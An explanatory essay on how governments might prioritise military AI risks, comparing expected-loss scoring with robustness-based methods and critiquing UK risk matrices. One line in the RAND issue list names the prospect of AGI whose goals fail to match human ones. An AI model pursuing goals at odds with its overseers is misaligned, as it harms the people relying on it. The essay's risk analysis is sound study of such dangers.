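# Choosing which military AI risks to address first: expected-loss scoring and robust strategies under deep uncertainty

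## The choice governments face and what deep uncertainty means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan operations, guide uncrewed vehicles and manage supplies. Some of the harm it might cause would be limited to a single engagement, as when software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher. A *strategic risk* is a possible harm to a state's overall security, to relations between states or to international stability. Governments cannot act on every strategic risk at once, because each response takes money, officials' time or diplomatic effort. For most of these risks, nobody has good figures for either the probability or the damage. Analysts disagree about how to choose which to address first. Some rank risks by probability multiplied by impact. Others look for measures that do acceptably well across many futures. A third group would start with that search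 and rank risks once the evidence allows it.

Two British ministries met the problem in practice in March 2024, when the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked RAND Europe, the European arm of the policy research institute RAND, for a short study of the strategic effects of military AI. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, reported the results. They had one month. In that time they interviewed 54 people from government, universities, think tanks and industry, and reviewed about 200 publications, which they had picked from a longlist of 1,500. They set out to map what could happen and made no forecast of the technology's most likely course, since they expected any such forecast to be wrong. They settled on ten priority issues:

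1. Economic disruption and economic warfare.
2. Information manipulation, for example with deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real), which could also mislead commanders in a crisis.
3. Changes to the productivity, mass and lethality of armed forces.
4. Erosion of the rules-based international order and its institutions.
5. AI-enabled repression, and the export of the tools for it.
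6. Empowerment of non-state actors such as terrorist groups, at worst with biological weapons.
7. Changes to the balance between military offence and defence.
8. Effects on escalation, the process by which a crisis grows into a war or a small war into a large one.
9. Effects on nuclear deterrence.
10. The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and of its goals failing to match human ones.

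The study grades the potential impact of these issues at three levels. "Significant" means that an issue could put a state at a disadvantage in rivalry below the threshold of armed conflict, "severe" means a disadvantage in conventional war, and "catastrophic" means a potential catastrophe or existential threat. Black and colleagues single out the issues with the greatest potential impact: information manipulation, non-state actors, AGI, and the linked effects on the offence–defence balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence. These are six of the ten issues, so the study does not give ministers a short list. Two years later, the lead author's *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black 2026) again covered lethality, the offence–defence balance, non-state actors and AGI, this time with an emphasis on the race to build it.

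### Why the study gave no likelihoods

All three grades concern impact. Black and colleagues did not estimate the likelihood of any of the ten issues, citing the acute uncertainty about military AI. They singled out the issues that most worried experts, either because they might do significant or severe harm to national interests in the short to medium term, or because they might do catastrophic harm later and need action now, since an international response takes so long to build. A one-month study was too short for a fuller ranking, but they urged governments to make one and keep it up to date.

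An issue can therefore rank high on the list because its worst case is terrible, however unlikely that case is. This ranking is a reasonable way to decide what to study next, but it is an incomplete guide to spending. It also follows neither of the two families of methods that the study later describes.

Risk-based methods suit problems where analysts are confident in their projections of both probability and impact. They are used to find strategies that perform as well as possible against a narrow set of scenarios. The other family suits problems where confidence in either projection is low, and is used to find strategies that keep regret small across the widest range of plausible scenarios. Black and colleagues call these methods uncertainty-based, but "robustness-based" is a plainer name because the goal is a robust strategy. The study gives two examples. Robust Decision Making tests strategies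 by computer in many scenarios and improves them where they fail, while Assumption-Based Planning identifies the assumptions a plan depends on and prepares for their failure. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a European policy study, is a recent civilian example. It starts from five courses AI development might take, from a plateau to a runaway take-off, and proposes twenty policy options meant to be robust across them.

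The RAND Europe team thought robustness-based methods were more promising as a starting point, with detailed risk modelling to follow as understanding improved. This was because a method that multiplies probability by impact needs both numbers, and the team found both poorly understood for military AI compared with fields where decades of study and experience have supplied data. In many cases, they wrote, "uncertainty" would be a better word than "risk".

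The same study calls the contest between near-term and existential risks a false dichotomy, and holds that governments and technology firms have the capacity to work on both. That may well be true, but a ministry that works on both still has to split a budget between them. Waiting for better evidence is sometimes a good option, but it is also a decision about priorities, because it leaves the existing budget in force. Black and colleagues argue that policymakers should not wait for perfect clarity on military AI.

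### The basic terms

A *measure* is any action that competes for money, time or diplomatic effort, such as setting up a crisis channel between two navies or screening synthetic DNA orders so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a pathogen.

A *scenario* is one internally consistent account of how the future might go, with no claim that it is likely. Paul Davis reviewed two decades of RAND's work in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012). He considers "war with North Korea" only a name, because it could describe many different wars. He says a usable scenario must specify the warning time, the forces and how well they perform, each side's aims, and the assumptions about what causes what. Without these details, two planners who agree to prepare for "an AI-driven crisis over Taiwan" may have quite different events in mind.

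*Probability* is how likely an event is over a stated period, and *impact* is how much harm it does if it happens. The period matters because a one per cent chance per year is close to a ten per cent chance over a decade. Multiplying each scenario's loss by its probability and adding up the results gives the *expected loss*, the central quantity in risk-based methods.

*Regret* is how much worse a measure does in a given scenario than the best available measure would have done. If a crisis causes 50 units of harm under the measure a government chose, and would have caused 20 under the best alternative, the regret is 30. Black and colleagues also use the word in its everyday sense when they write of outcomes that would cause the biggest regret, such as unintended escalation to nuclear war. In the technical sense, even a disastrous scenario has zero regret if every available measure would have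 led to the same harm.

Davis counts five meanings of "risk", including the financial one, the volatility of a price. The meaning most likely to confuse a debate about priorities is common in the US government. When officials move money from programme B to programme A, they say they are accepting more risk in B, even if they moved it because they no longer think B needs as much. Davis uses the ordinary English meaning, in which risk is the potential for something adverse to happen and its extent depends on likelihood and consequences together.

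### Normal and deep uncertainty

Davis uses the term *normal uncertainty* for cases where people understand the phenomenon and know how to value the outcomes. A poker player does not know the next card, but knows the deck and the stakes, and can work out the odds. Standard tools are enough in such cases, whether probability calculations or sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes an assumption and checks whether the answer changes. A long record of past cases is not required, because Davis allows subjective probabilities, the considered judgements of informed people, provided they are soundly reached. Much of the later disagreement over military AI is about whether anyone can reach such judgements soundly.

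People face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know with confidence at least one of three things: the model that describes the phenomenon, the relevant probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Military AI has examples of all three gaps.

A model is an account of what causes what, whether it runs on a computer or exists only in a planner's head. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes a civilian case that shows the risk of leaving something out. Most forecasts of passenger traffic through the Channel Tunnel did not account for low-cost airlines or for how ferry companies would change their prices. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had not reached the predicted passenger numbers. More careful probabilities within those models would not have helped, because the models did not include the airlines.

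The gaps are wider with military AI. Burdette writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* that researchers are still at an early stage of understanding how AI will change warfighting. One of the four competitions is between hiding and finding. If AI mostly helps the side that searches, mobile missile launchers become easier to destroy, and a state that fears losing them has a reason to fire early in a crisis. If AI mostly helps the side that hides, for instance through better decoys, the launchers become safer and the pressure to fire early eases. An analyst who does not know which side AI will help more cannot tell whether it will weaken or strengthen nuclear deterrence, let alone by how much.

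An analyst may have a believable account of how a military AI risk could cause harm and still lack the probabilities needed to rank it. For example, militaries are adopting decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025), the integration of AI raises the likelihood of miscalculation and misperception between adversaries. Even if this is right, ranking the risk by probability and impact also requires a starting probability and the size of the increase. A rise in the yearly chance of a war by miscalculation from one in a thousand to two in a thousand adds 0.1 percentage points, while a rise from one in a hundred to one in twenty adds four, so a ministry might sensibly pay forty times as much to prevent the second. There have been few serious crises between nuclear powers,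 and fewer with such systems on both sides, so analysts have too few cases to estimate these probabilities by counting.

People can agree on what will happen and still disagree about **the value of the outcomes**. The US Department of Defense has an "AI-first" approach that includes AI support for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) recounts that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture the former Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though nobody has confirmed the details. Anthropic's terms forbid using the model for violent or destructive ends. The department can therefore count as a gain a use that Anthropic classes as misuse, and more data about the operation would not settle whose valuation is right. The same disagreement affects the list of ten issues, since more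 lethal forces are an opportunity for the state that owns them and a risk for its neighbour. Somebody also has to decide how much slow damage to democratic politics is as bad as a small added chance of nuclear war.

Marchau and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, taken from Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, three of the researchers behind RAND's robust methods. Under this definition, uncertainty is also deep when the parties to a decision *cannot agree* on the model, the probabilities or the values. This matters when a minister's advisers are all confident but contradict one another, because the minister then faces deep uncertainty even though each adviser might claim to face only normal uncertainty. Black and colleagues report that Britain, the United States, Russia and China disagree in this way about the level of risk, which makes joint priorities harder to set.

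Only some of the uncertainty about military AI is deep. Analysts can use ordinary statistics to estimate how often an image classifier mislabels the kinds of vehicle it has been tested on and, within limits, what a screening programme will cost. Most real decisions involve both kinds of uncertainty.

### The largest risk and the best measure

A government can know which risk is largest without knowing which measure does the most good for its cost, but people often confuse the two questions.

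Risks and measures are separate in the RAND Europe study. After choosing the ten issues, Black and colleagues map them against eight kinds of measure, which range from faster adoption of AI in Britain's own forces to confidence-building with rivals and small-group agreements on nuclear and biological dangers. The mapping is many-to-many, so a government cannot work down the list of risks by adopting one measure for each. Sharing knowledge about military AI risks, for example, bears on all ten issues, while confidence-building bears on escalation, nuclear deterrence and several more. The mapping does not include costs or estimates of how much each measure would reduce each risk. Black and colleagues list finding out which measures work as a priority for further research.

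Ranking risks by expected harm can give a different order from ranking them by how much harm a given budget would prevent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a middle-sized power has £50 million to spend. It estimates the expected harm over ten years at 1,000 units from a rival's AGI project going wrong and 200 units from a clash between uncrewed warships. It has almost no influence over the rival's laboratories, so the best programme its officials can devise would remove only 1 per cent of the AGI risk, or 10 units. The same money would pay for an incident channel and agreed rules of behaviour at sea, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Officials think this would halve the risk of a clash, removing 100 units. The money would therefore prevent ten times as much harm if spent at sea, even though the AGI risk is five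 times as large.

The size of a risk still matters because it limits how much any measure can achieve. No measure can remove more than 200 units from the naval risk, whereas a programme that removed just over a tenth of the AGI risk would achieve a larger reduction than the incident channel. This is a fair argument for spending something to find out whether a large risk is really as difficult to reduce as it looks. A state that cannot change the probability of a disaster may also be able to reduce its impact, for example through stockpiles or hardened networks, and officials who ask only how to prevent the event will miss those measures.

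The comparison depends on the one per cent and fifty per cent figures, which are estimates of how much each measure would reduce its risk. A ministry can be deeply uncertain about these effects as well as about the risks themselves, and the effects are often harder to estimate. If the incident channel removed only four per cent of the naval risk, it would save 8 units, less than the AGI programme.

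## The case for ranking by expected loss

People who rank by expected loss accept that the effects of measures are hard to estimate. They reply that every budget rests on some estimate of those effects, and that others can correct an estimate only if somebody writes it down. For scenarios that cover all the possibilities without overlapping, with probabilities *p* and losses *L* in a common unit such as money or lives, the expected loss is

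EL = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

A measure may change the probabilities, the losses or both, so an analyst does the sum twice, once without the measure and once with it. The figure used for ranking is the reduction in expected loss per unit of cost:

(EL without the measure − EL with the measure) ÷ cost of the measure

Suppose a navy worries about AI software that warns of attacks. Over the next ten years, its officials put the chance of a limited clash at 9 per cent, with a loss of 100 units, and the chance of a major war at 1 per cent, with a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is 9 + 100 = 109 units. A second, independent way of checking warnings would cost £10 million and halve the chance of a major war, reducing the expected loss by 50 units, or 5 per £1 million. An agreement with the rival on rescue and joint investigation after a clash would cost £1 million and cut the loss from a clash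 to 20 units. This would reduce the expected loss by 7.2 units per £1 million, so the agreement ranks first. With £11 million, the navy should fund both.

With only £10 million, the ranking fails, because the navy would buy the agreement, be unable to afford the warning check, and save 7.2 units when it could have saved 50. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, used simulations to measure how much risk reduction such failures lose. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 per cent of the greatest possible reduction at every budget except the smallest, which paid for very few measures. Simple scores such as probability times impact achieved as little as 60 per cent, because they rank risks by size and ignore the cost of reducing them. Cox chose conditions that favoured the simple scores, including measures that did not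 affect one another.

### The argument from coherence

The theoretical case comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown that a person with consistent preferences among lotteries acts as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, they took the probabilities as given. Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences alone.

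He started with *states* of the world, which the person cannot control, and *acts*, each of which leads to some outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out his six axioms, which in plain words are roughly these:

1. The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states do not affect the choice between them. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
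3. If one outcome is better than another, it is better in every state.
4. If a person would rather stake a small prize on one event than on another, the same goes for a large prize.
5. The person is not indifferent between all acts.
6. If one act is better than another, the person can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part, even to something terrible, does not reverse the preference.

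Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility scale, for which the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Expected loss is expected utility with the sign reversed, provided the loss figures reflect how bad the outcomes are for the person choosing. A government that thinks a million deaths are more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths has to assign them more than a thousand times the loss.

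The theorem lets an outsider infer a ministry's beliefs from its budget. If a ministry refuses to pay £1 million for a measure that would certainly prevent a £500 million loss if a particular crisis occurred, and only money is at stake, it is acting as if the crisis has a chance of less than 1 in 500. It may never have discussed that number, and may even deny having one. Defenders say it would do better to state the figure and ask whether anyone believes it. *Probabilities Without Measurements* argues more briefly that people's degrees of belief end up driving their decisions anyway, so the best they can do is make those beliefs as accurate as possible, using frequency data where they have it.

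A ministry could satisfy all six of the theorem's axioms with wildly inaccurate probabilities, since coherence only requires its preferences to agree with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the probabilities derived from a person's preferences need not be what that person actually believes, although it treats actual belief as the best explanation of coherent choices. The theorem also does not require anyone to calculate expected utility. The encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard for judging decisions, which a person might meet by some other procedure.

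Two of the axioms are harder to accept for strategic risks than for everyday bets. The first rules out the answer "I cannot compare these", which many officials would give if asked to weigh slow damage to democratic politics against a small added chance of nuclear war. The sixth rules out refusing every gain that comes with any chance of nuclear war, however small. Its defenders have a good reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, about a similar axiom, that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Governments that keep nuclear weapons for deterrence also accept some chance of nuclear war in return for a benefit.

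The sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the choice of act does not change the probabilities of the states, but a crisis channel is meant to change the probability of war. To avoid this problem, an analyst can redefine the states, for instance as the ways a rival would react to a call. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's solution is simpler. His version of the theory uses the probability of each outcome *given* the act. The calculation for the navy used this method, with one probability of war for each choice.

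### What written numbers are good for

Many officials who don't know Savage's work favour numbers for practical reasons. One is that a common unit lets them compare unlike risks. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the size of the environmental threats it managed with the staff, money and attention it gave to each. Its resources had followed public perceptions instead of going mainly to the risks its staff thought largest. This does not prove that the agency misspent its money, since the largest risks may have been the most expensive to reduce, but the comparison gave it a specific discrepancy to explain.

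Numbers also help to separate the analyst's job from the politician's. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this division of labour to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found quantitative risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only quantify a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now set such limits for themselves, including for military uses. If limits and risk estimates are published, anyone can compare them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for quantitative thresholds because people can then tell when they are approaching one.

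Starr also associated treating the social cost of accidents as simply proportional to expected direct harm with autocracies, where nobody consults the public's values and the decision becomes nearly automatic. This criticism applies to an expected-loss ranking unless somebody answerable to the public has settled the loss figures.

The third practical reason is that people can learn from a number that turns out wrong. An adviser who calls a risk "serious" can claim to have been right whatever happens, but one who gives probabilities such as "20 per cent this year" for many different events builds up a record that can be checked against outcomes. Such checks have shown that even crude formulas can do well. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a summary of the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard's work, cites evidence that simple weighted scores beat clinicians' intuition,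 even when the weights themselves came from intuition, because people are better at spotting the important factors than at combining them. Hubbard rejects risk matrices partly because nobody checks their scores. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) reaches a similar position on security threats and recommends combining simple, fully quantitative models with managers' judgement.

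### Getting probabilities without a long record

For an event that has rarely or never happened, analysts usually break the path to it into steps. An *event tree* starts from an initiating event and branches wherever events could go more than one way. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its possible causes. Suppose officials expect an AI system to give two false reports of a missile launch per decade. They think operators would miss the error one time in ten, commanders would act on it one time in twenty, and the other side would respond with force one time in five. Multiplying gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.002, or about a 0.2 per cent chance of an exchange of fire per decade.

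All these figures are invented, but a real ministry could learn something about the first two from tests and exercises, and would need judgement only for the others. Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. If operators and commanders rely on the same software, an error that misleads the operators will probably mislead the commanders too. Raising the commanders' figure from one in twenty to one in two multiplies the final result by ten.

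When data are insufficient, analysts use *structured expert elicitation*, a set of procedures for getting numerical estimates from specialists while limiting the usual biases. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) predicts that early AI risk models will depend heavily on it, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. In one version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then compare their reasoning and privately answer again. An analyst fits a probability distribution to each set of answers, so the calculation includes the uncertainty.

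Experts differ in *calibration*, which is how well their confidence matches the facts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy happen. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Nobody can score forecasts of nuclear war this way, but a ministry can score its experts on questions that resolve within a year, such as the number of dangerous encounters at sea, and give more weight to those who do well. This assumes that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

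### A worked model: AI-assisted ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied most of these techniques to AI. The team, led from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Cybercrime is easier to model than most strategic risks because it happens constantly, although attackers and victims both hide much of what they know. The team's most fully documented model covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack small firms, steal their data and encrypt their computers.

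The expected yearly loss is the number of gangs multiplied by the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage when it does. Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors assuming that attackers get no real help from AI. They started from about 700 criminal groups and individuals that rent ransomware, and judged that about 200 were gangs of the right size and skill. They assumed that 40 per cent of these gangs attack firms of this size, 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29 per cent of those that do both break in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

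For the chance of success, the team used an established catalogue of the stages of an attack, MITRE ATT&CK. Getting in had a 60 per cent chance of success, running malicious code 50 per cent, gaining administrator rights 70 per cent, and so on through nine uncertain stages. The product is 6.4 per cent. With 200 attempts a year and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected loss is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

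The team could check its estimate against actual ransom payments. Its figures imply that such gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms, and if every ransomware criminal earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million. The actual total for 2024 was $813 million, according to the blockchain analysts Chainalysis. A critic can also see which number to dispute. Someone who thinks that 80 per cent of the gangs both steal and encrypt data can double that factor, which doubles the final loss.

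Murray and colleagues next estimated how much AI helps attackers. They tied most of the factors to one of two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They asked what each factor would become if attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this one model, which was too slow to repeat for the other eight. So the team also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and used its answers for all nine models.

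A *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others, linked the estimates. A higher benchmark score can raise several factors at once, so the network represented AI skill as their shared cause. The computer then drew a value for every factor from one simulated expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times.

| Attackers' AI | Most likely yearly loss | 5th to 95th percentile |
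|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve all tasks in both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value is nearly the same as the $102 million without AI, but the two are not comparable because the first is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. Multiplying the most likely values of the AI-assisted factors in the same way gives about $260 million, two and a half times the figure without AI. A ranking by expected loss needs the mean rather than either AI-assisted figure. In distributions with such a long upper tail, the mean is well above the most likely value because a few very large possible losses pull it up.

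Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they come from experts simulated by a language model. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total loss, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. But one of them apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower than it. The risk model also leaves out how defenders would respond to better attacks.

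AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and lowered it in two, which cover espionage by top-tier states and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of this decrease arose because the language model narrowed the ranges it was given. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the figures can help with relative questions such as which risks to put first.

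That advice is sounder for comparing measures against the same risk than for comparing different risks. Suppose one measure would cut the success rate of these attacks by 30 per cent, and another, at the same cost, would cut the damage per attack by 10 per cent. The first saves three times as much whether the yearly loss is $9 million or $1.75 billion, because both savings are percentages of the same total. A government can therefore rank the two measures even if its estimate of that total is very uncertain. Ransomware and a naval clash have separate totals, so a 200-fold range in one could easily reverse their order.

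### Choosing the whole set of measures

A priority list scores each measure as if the government would buy nothing else. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argued that working down such a list fails to achieve the greatest benefit for the money whenever the measures' risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, as he thinks they often are.

Overlap is the simplest case. Suppose the expected loss is 100 units from a war started by a false warning and 60 from an engineered pathogen. A ministry has £20 million, and each of three measures costs £10 million. Training crews to question warnings would cut the war risk by 60 per cent, an independent sensor would cut it by 50 per cent, and screening DNA orders would cut the pathogen risk by 50 per cent. Scored separately, the measures prevent 60, 50 and 30 units of loss, so the ministry buys the training and the sensor. But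 after the training, only 40 units of the war risk remain, and the sensor removes half of those. Together the two measures prevent 80 units, while training plus DNA screening would have prevented 90. If the sensor catches only errors that trained crews would have caught anyway, the training and the sensor together prevent just 60.

Scoring measures separately can also undervalue those that depend on each other. Early detection of a new pathogen does little good without a vaccine or treatment, and a stockpile does less good if the pathogen is detected late. Each measure might score too low to be funded on its own, even if the two together were the best use of the money.

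Correlation can matter even when the savings add up. Suppose two agreements each have a 50 per cent chance of working and would each save 100 units if they did. If both depend on the same rival keeping its word, either both will work or both will fail, and the chance of saving nothing is 50 per cent. If they depend on two unconnected rivals, that chance is 25 per cent. The expected saving is 100 units either way. A government that considers a loss twice as large to be more than twice as bad should prefer the second pair, for the same reason that investors spread their money over several companies.

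Cox's remedy is to treat the budget as a portfolio, estimating the expected benefit of each affordable combination of measures and choosing the best one. This still uses probabilities and losses, but applies them to the whole budget. His argument therefore corrects the expected-loss approach but keeps its foundation. He judges priority lists by expected utility, the quantity in Savage's theorem, and finds that they fail to maximize it.

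The correction makes the method harder to apply. Twenty possible measures form more than a million combinations. A computer can search through them, but no panel of experts could judge the effect of each, so the analyst needs a model, such as an event tree, that shows where the measures overlap. The ministry also needs to know how likely things are to fail together, which is harder to judge than how likely each is to fail alone. A simpler compromise is to bundle the measures that interact strongly and rank the bundles by expected loss prevented per pound.

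The way officials present the choice may also matter. An experiment discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum under the heading *research people do not allocate enough resources to risks* found that people are fairly good at comparing groceries by price per ounce, but less good at choosing measures against existential risks by risk reduction per dollar. The researchers suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its total risk reduction.

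## Risk matrices and national risk registers in practice

National risk assessments usually use a *risk matrix*, a grid that sorts risks by bands of likelihood and impact. The matrix uses the two ingredients of expected loss, probability and impact, without multiplying them. Few assessments model every combination of measures. In Britain's well-documented version, the government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an outline of it as the National Risk Register, most recently in July 2026. The entries range from plant pests to nuclear miscalculation by other states.

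### How Britain scores a risk

A government department owns each risk and writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for it. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The department estimates how likely the scenario is to happen at least once in a set period. It also scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and international relations, and these scores together produce a single impact score. The *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the following bands, with deaths and cost as two examples of the impact scale.

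| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The 2026 guide keeps the same likelihood bands. The scores for new cyber risks in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also fit the 2025 impact scale.

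Departments estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from data and models. For attacks, they weigh the attacker's intent against its capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result to a percentage so that both kinds of risk can be plotted on the same matrix.

The UK government has changed the time periods it uses to assess risks since 2019. Its guidance for that year's assessment included a risk only if it could credibly happen within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to attack a vulnerable target. Departments then scored the chance of the scenario happening within one year, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the 2019 method. For the 2023 register, they scored malicious risks over two years and all others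 over five, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The 2025 and 2026 editions use the same periods. The 2023 and 2025 accounts of the method mention no minimum probability.

The percentages that separate the bands stayed the same when the periods changed. A hazard with a 2 per cent chance per year scored 3 under the 2019 method. The same hazard now scores 4, because its chance over five years is nearly 10 per cent.

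Using different periods for attacks and accidents also makes the two harder to compare. A 4 per cent chance over two years is about 2 per cent a year, while a 4 per cent chance over five years is about 0.8 per cent a year, but both score 3. The government uses the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats change much more quickly. That is a fair reason, but anyone comparing the two kinds of risk should first convert both to yearly figures.

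Scoring a risk on one scenario can leave out most of the expected loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that failures of missile-warning software have a 20 per cent chance of killing 100 people, a 2 per cent chance of killing 1,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 100,000. The three cases contribute 20, 20 and 100 expected deaths. A department that chose the middle case as its reasonable worst case would count only 20 of the 140 expected deaths.

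Experts from outside the department then challenge its work. In 2019 ten groups, covering subjects from cyber attacks to behavioural science, reviewed the risks that cut across most departments. The 2026 guide describes its panels, drawn from industry, charities, academia and local bodies, as a protection against groupthink. The protection is only partial because the experts start from figures submitted by a department, whereas experts using the IDEA protocol start from their own private estimates.

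### How much one cell can hide

Two risks can both score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact but have very different expected losses. A 1 per cent chance of killing 201 people gives an expected loss of about 2 deaths, while a 5 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people gives 50, about 25 times as many. Expected financial losses can differ 50-fold, because likelihood can vary fivefold within the cell and cost can vary tenfold, from £1 billion to £10 billion. If the larger risk is an attack scored over two years and the smaller is an accident scored over five, their expected deaths per year differ by a factor of about 62.

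Some cells at the edges of the matrix cover even wider ranges. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit in the published scale, and even with the 2019 minimum of 1 in 100,000, a risk at the top of the band is 200 times as likely as one at the bottom. The top impact band has no upper limit. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK and a nuclear war could kill millions, but both would get the same impact score of 5 as a dam collapse that killed 1,100.

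Officials also group some of the most sensitive risks, such as attacks on infrastructure, and plot the average of their scores. Because each step on the impact scale is a multiple of the one before, the average understates the worst risk in the group. An attack costing £300 million scores 3 and one costing £30 billion scores 5, so their average score is 4, even though their average cost of about £15 billion scores 5.

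In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards, a flaw he called *poor resolution*. A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. On the British scale, a 6 per cent chance of 210 deaths scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. A 4 per cent chance of 900 deaths scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, so it ranks lower, even though its expected loss is 36 deaths, nearly three times the other's 13.

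These errors are worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more harmful events are rarer. Cox showed this with a four-cell grid in which likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A risk that is low on both scales rates "low", and a risk that is high on only one rates "medium". Suppose that for every risk, likelihood equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with 0.375 on both scales rates low and has an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 rates medium, but its expected loss is only 0.035. Every low-rated risk on this line has an expected loss above 0.125, and every medium-rated risk has one below it. An official who always put medium risks ahead of low ones would therefore be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing by coin toss.

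Strategic risks probably follow this pattern to some extent, since small clashes between states are more common than major wars. Cox's analysis also implies that no cell in the lowest likelihood column can have the top rating if a top rating must always mean a larger expected loss than a bottom rating. The column extends down to a likelihood of zero, so each of its cells includes risks with almost no expected loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war could therefore be the largest risk on the grid and still not get the top rating.

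Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's warning on real data in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015). They chose infections from contaminated blood transfusions, where the more severe harms are less frequent. They estimated each risk from recorded experience and compared the results with the ratings from a matrix. The ratings were misleading in the way Cox predicted, but the problem was limited in practice. They advised that matrices should still inform decisions but not determine them.

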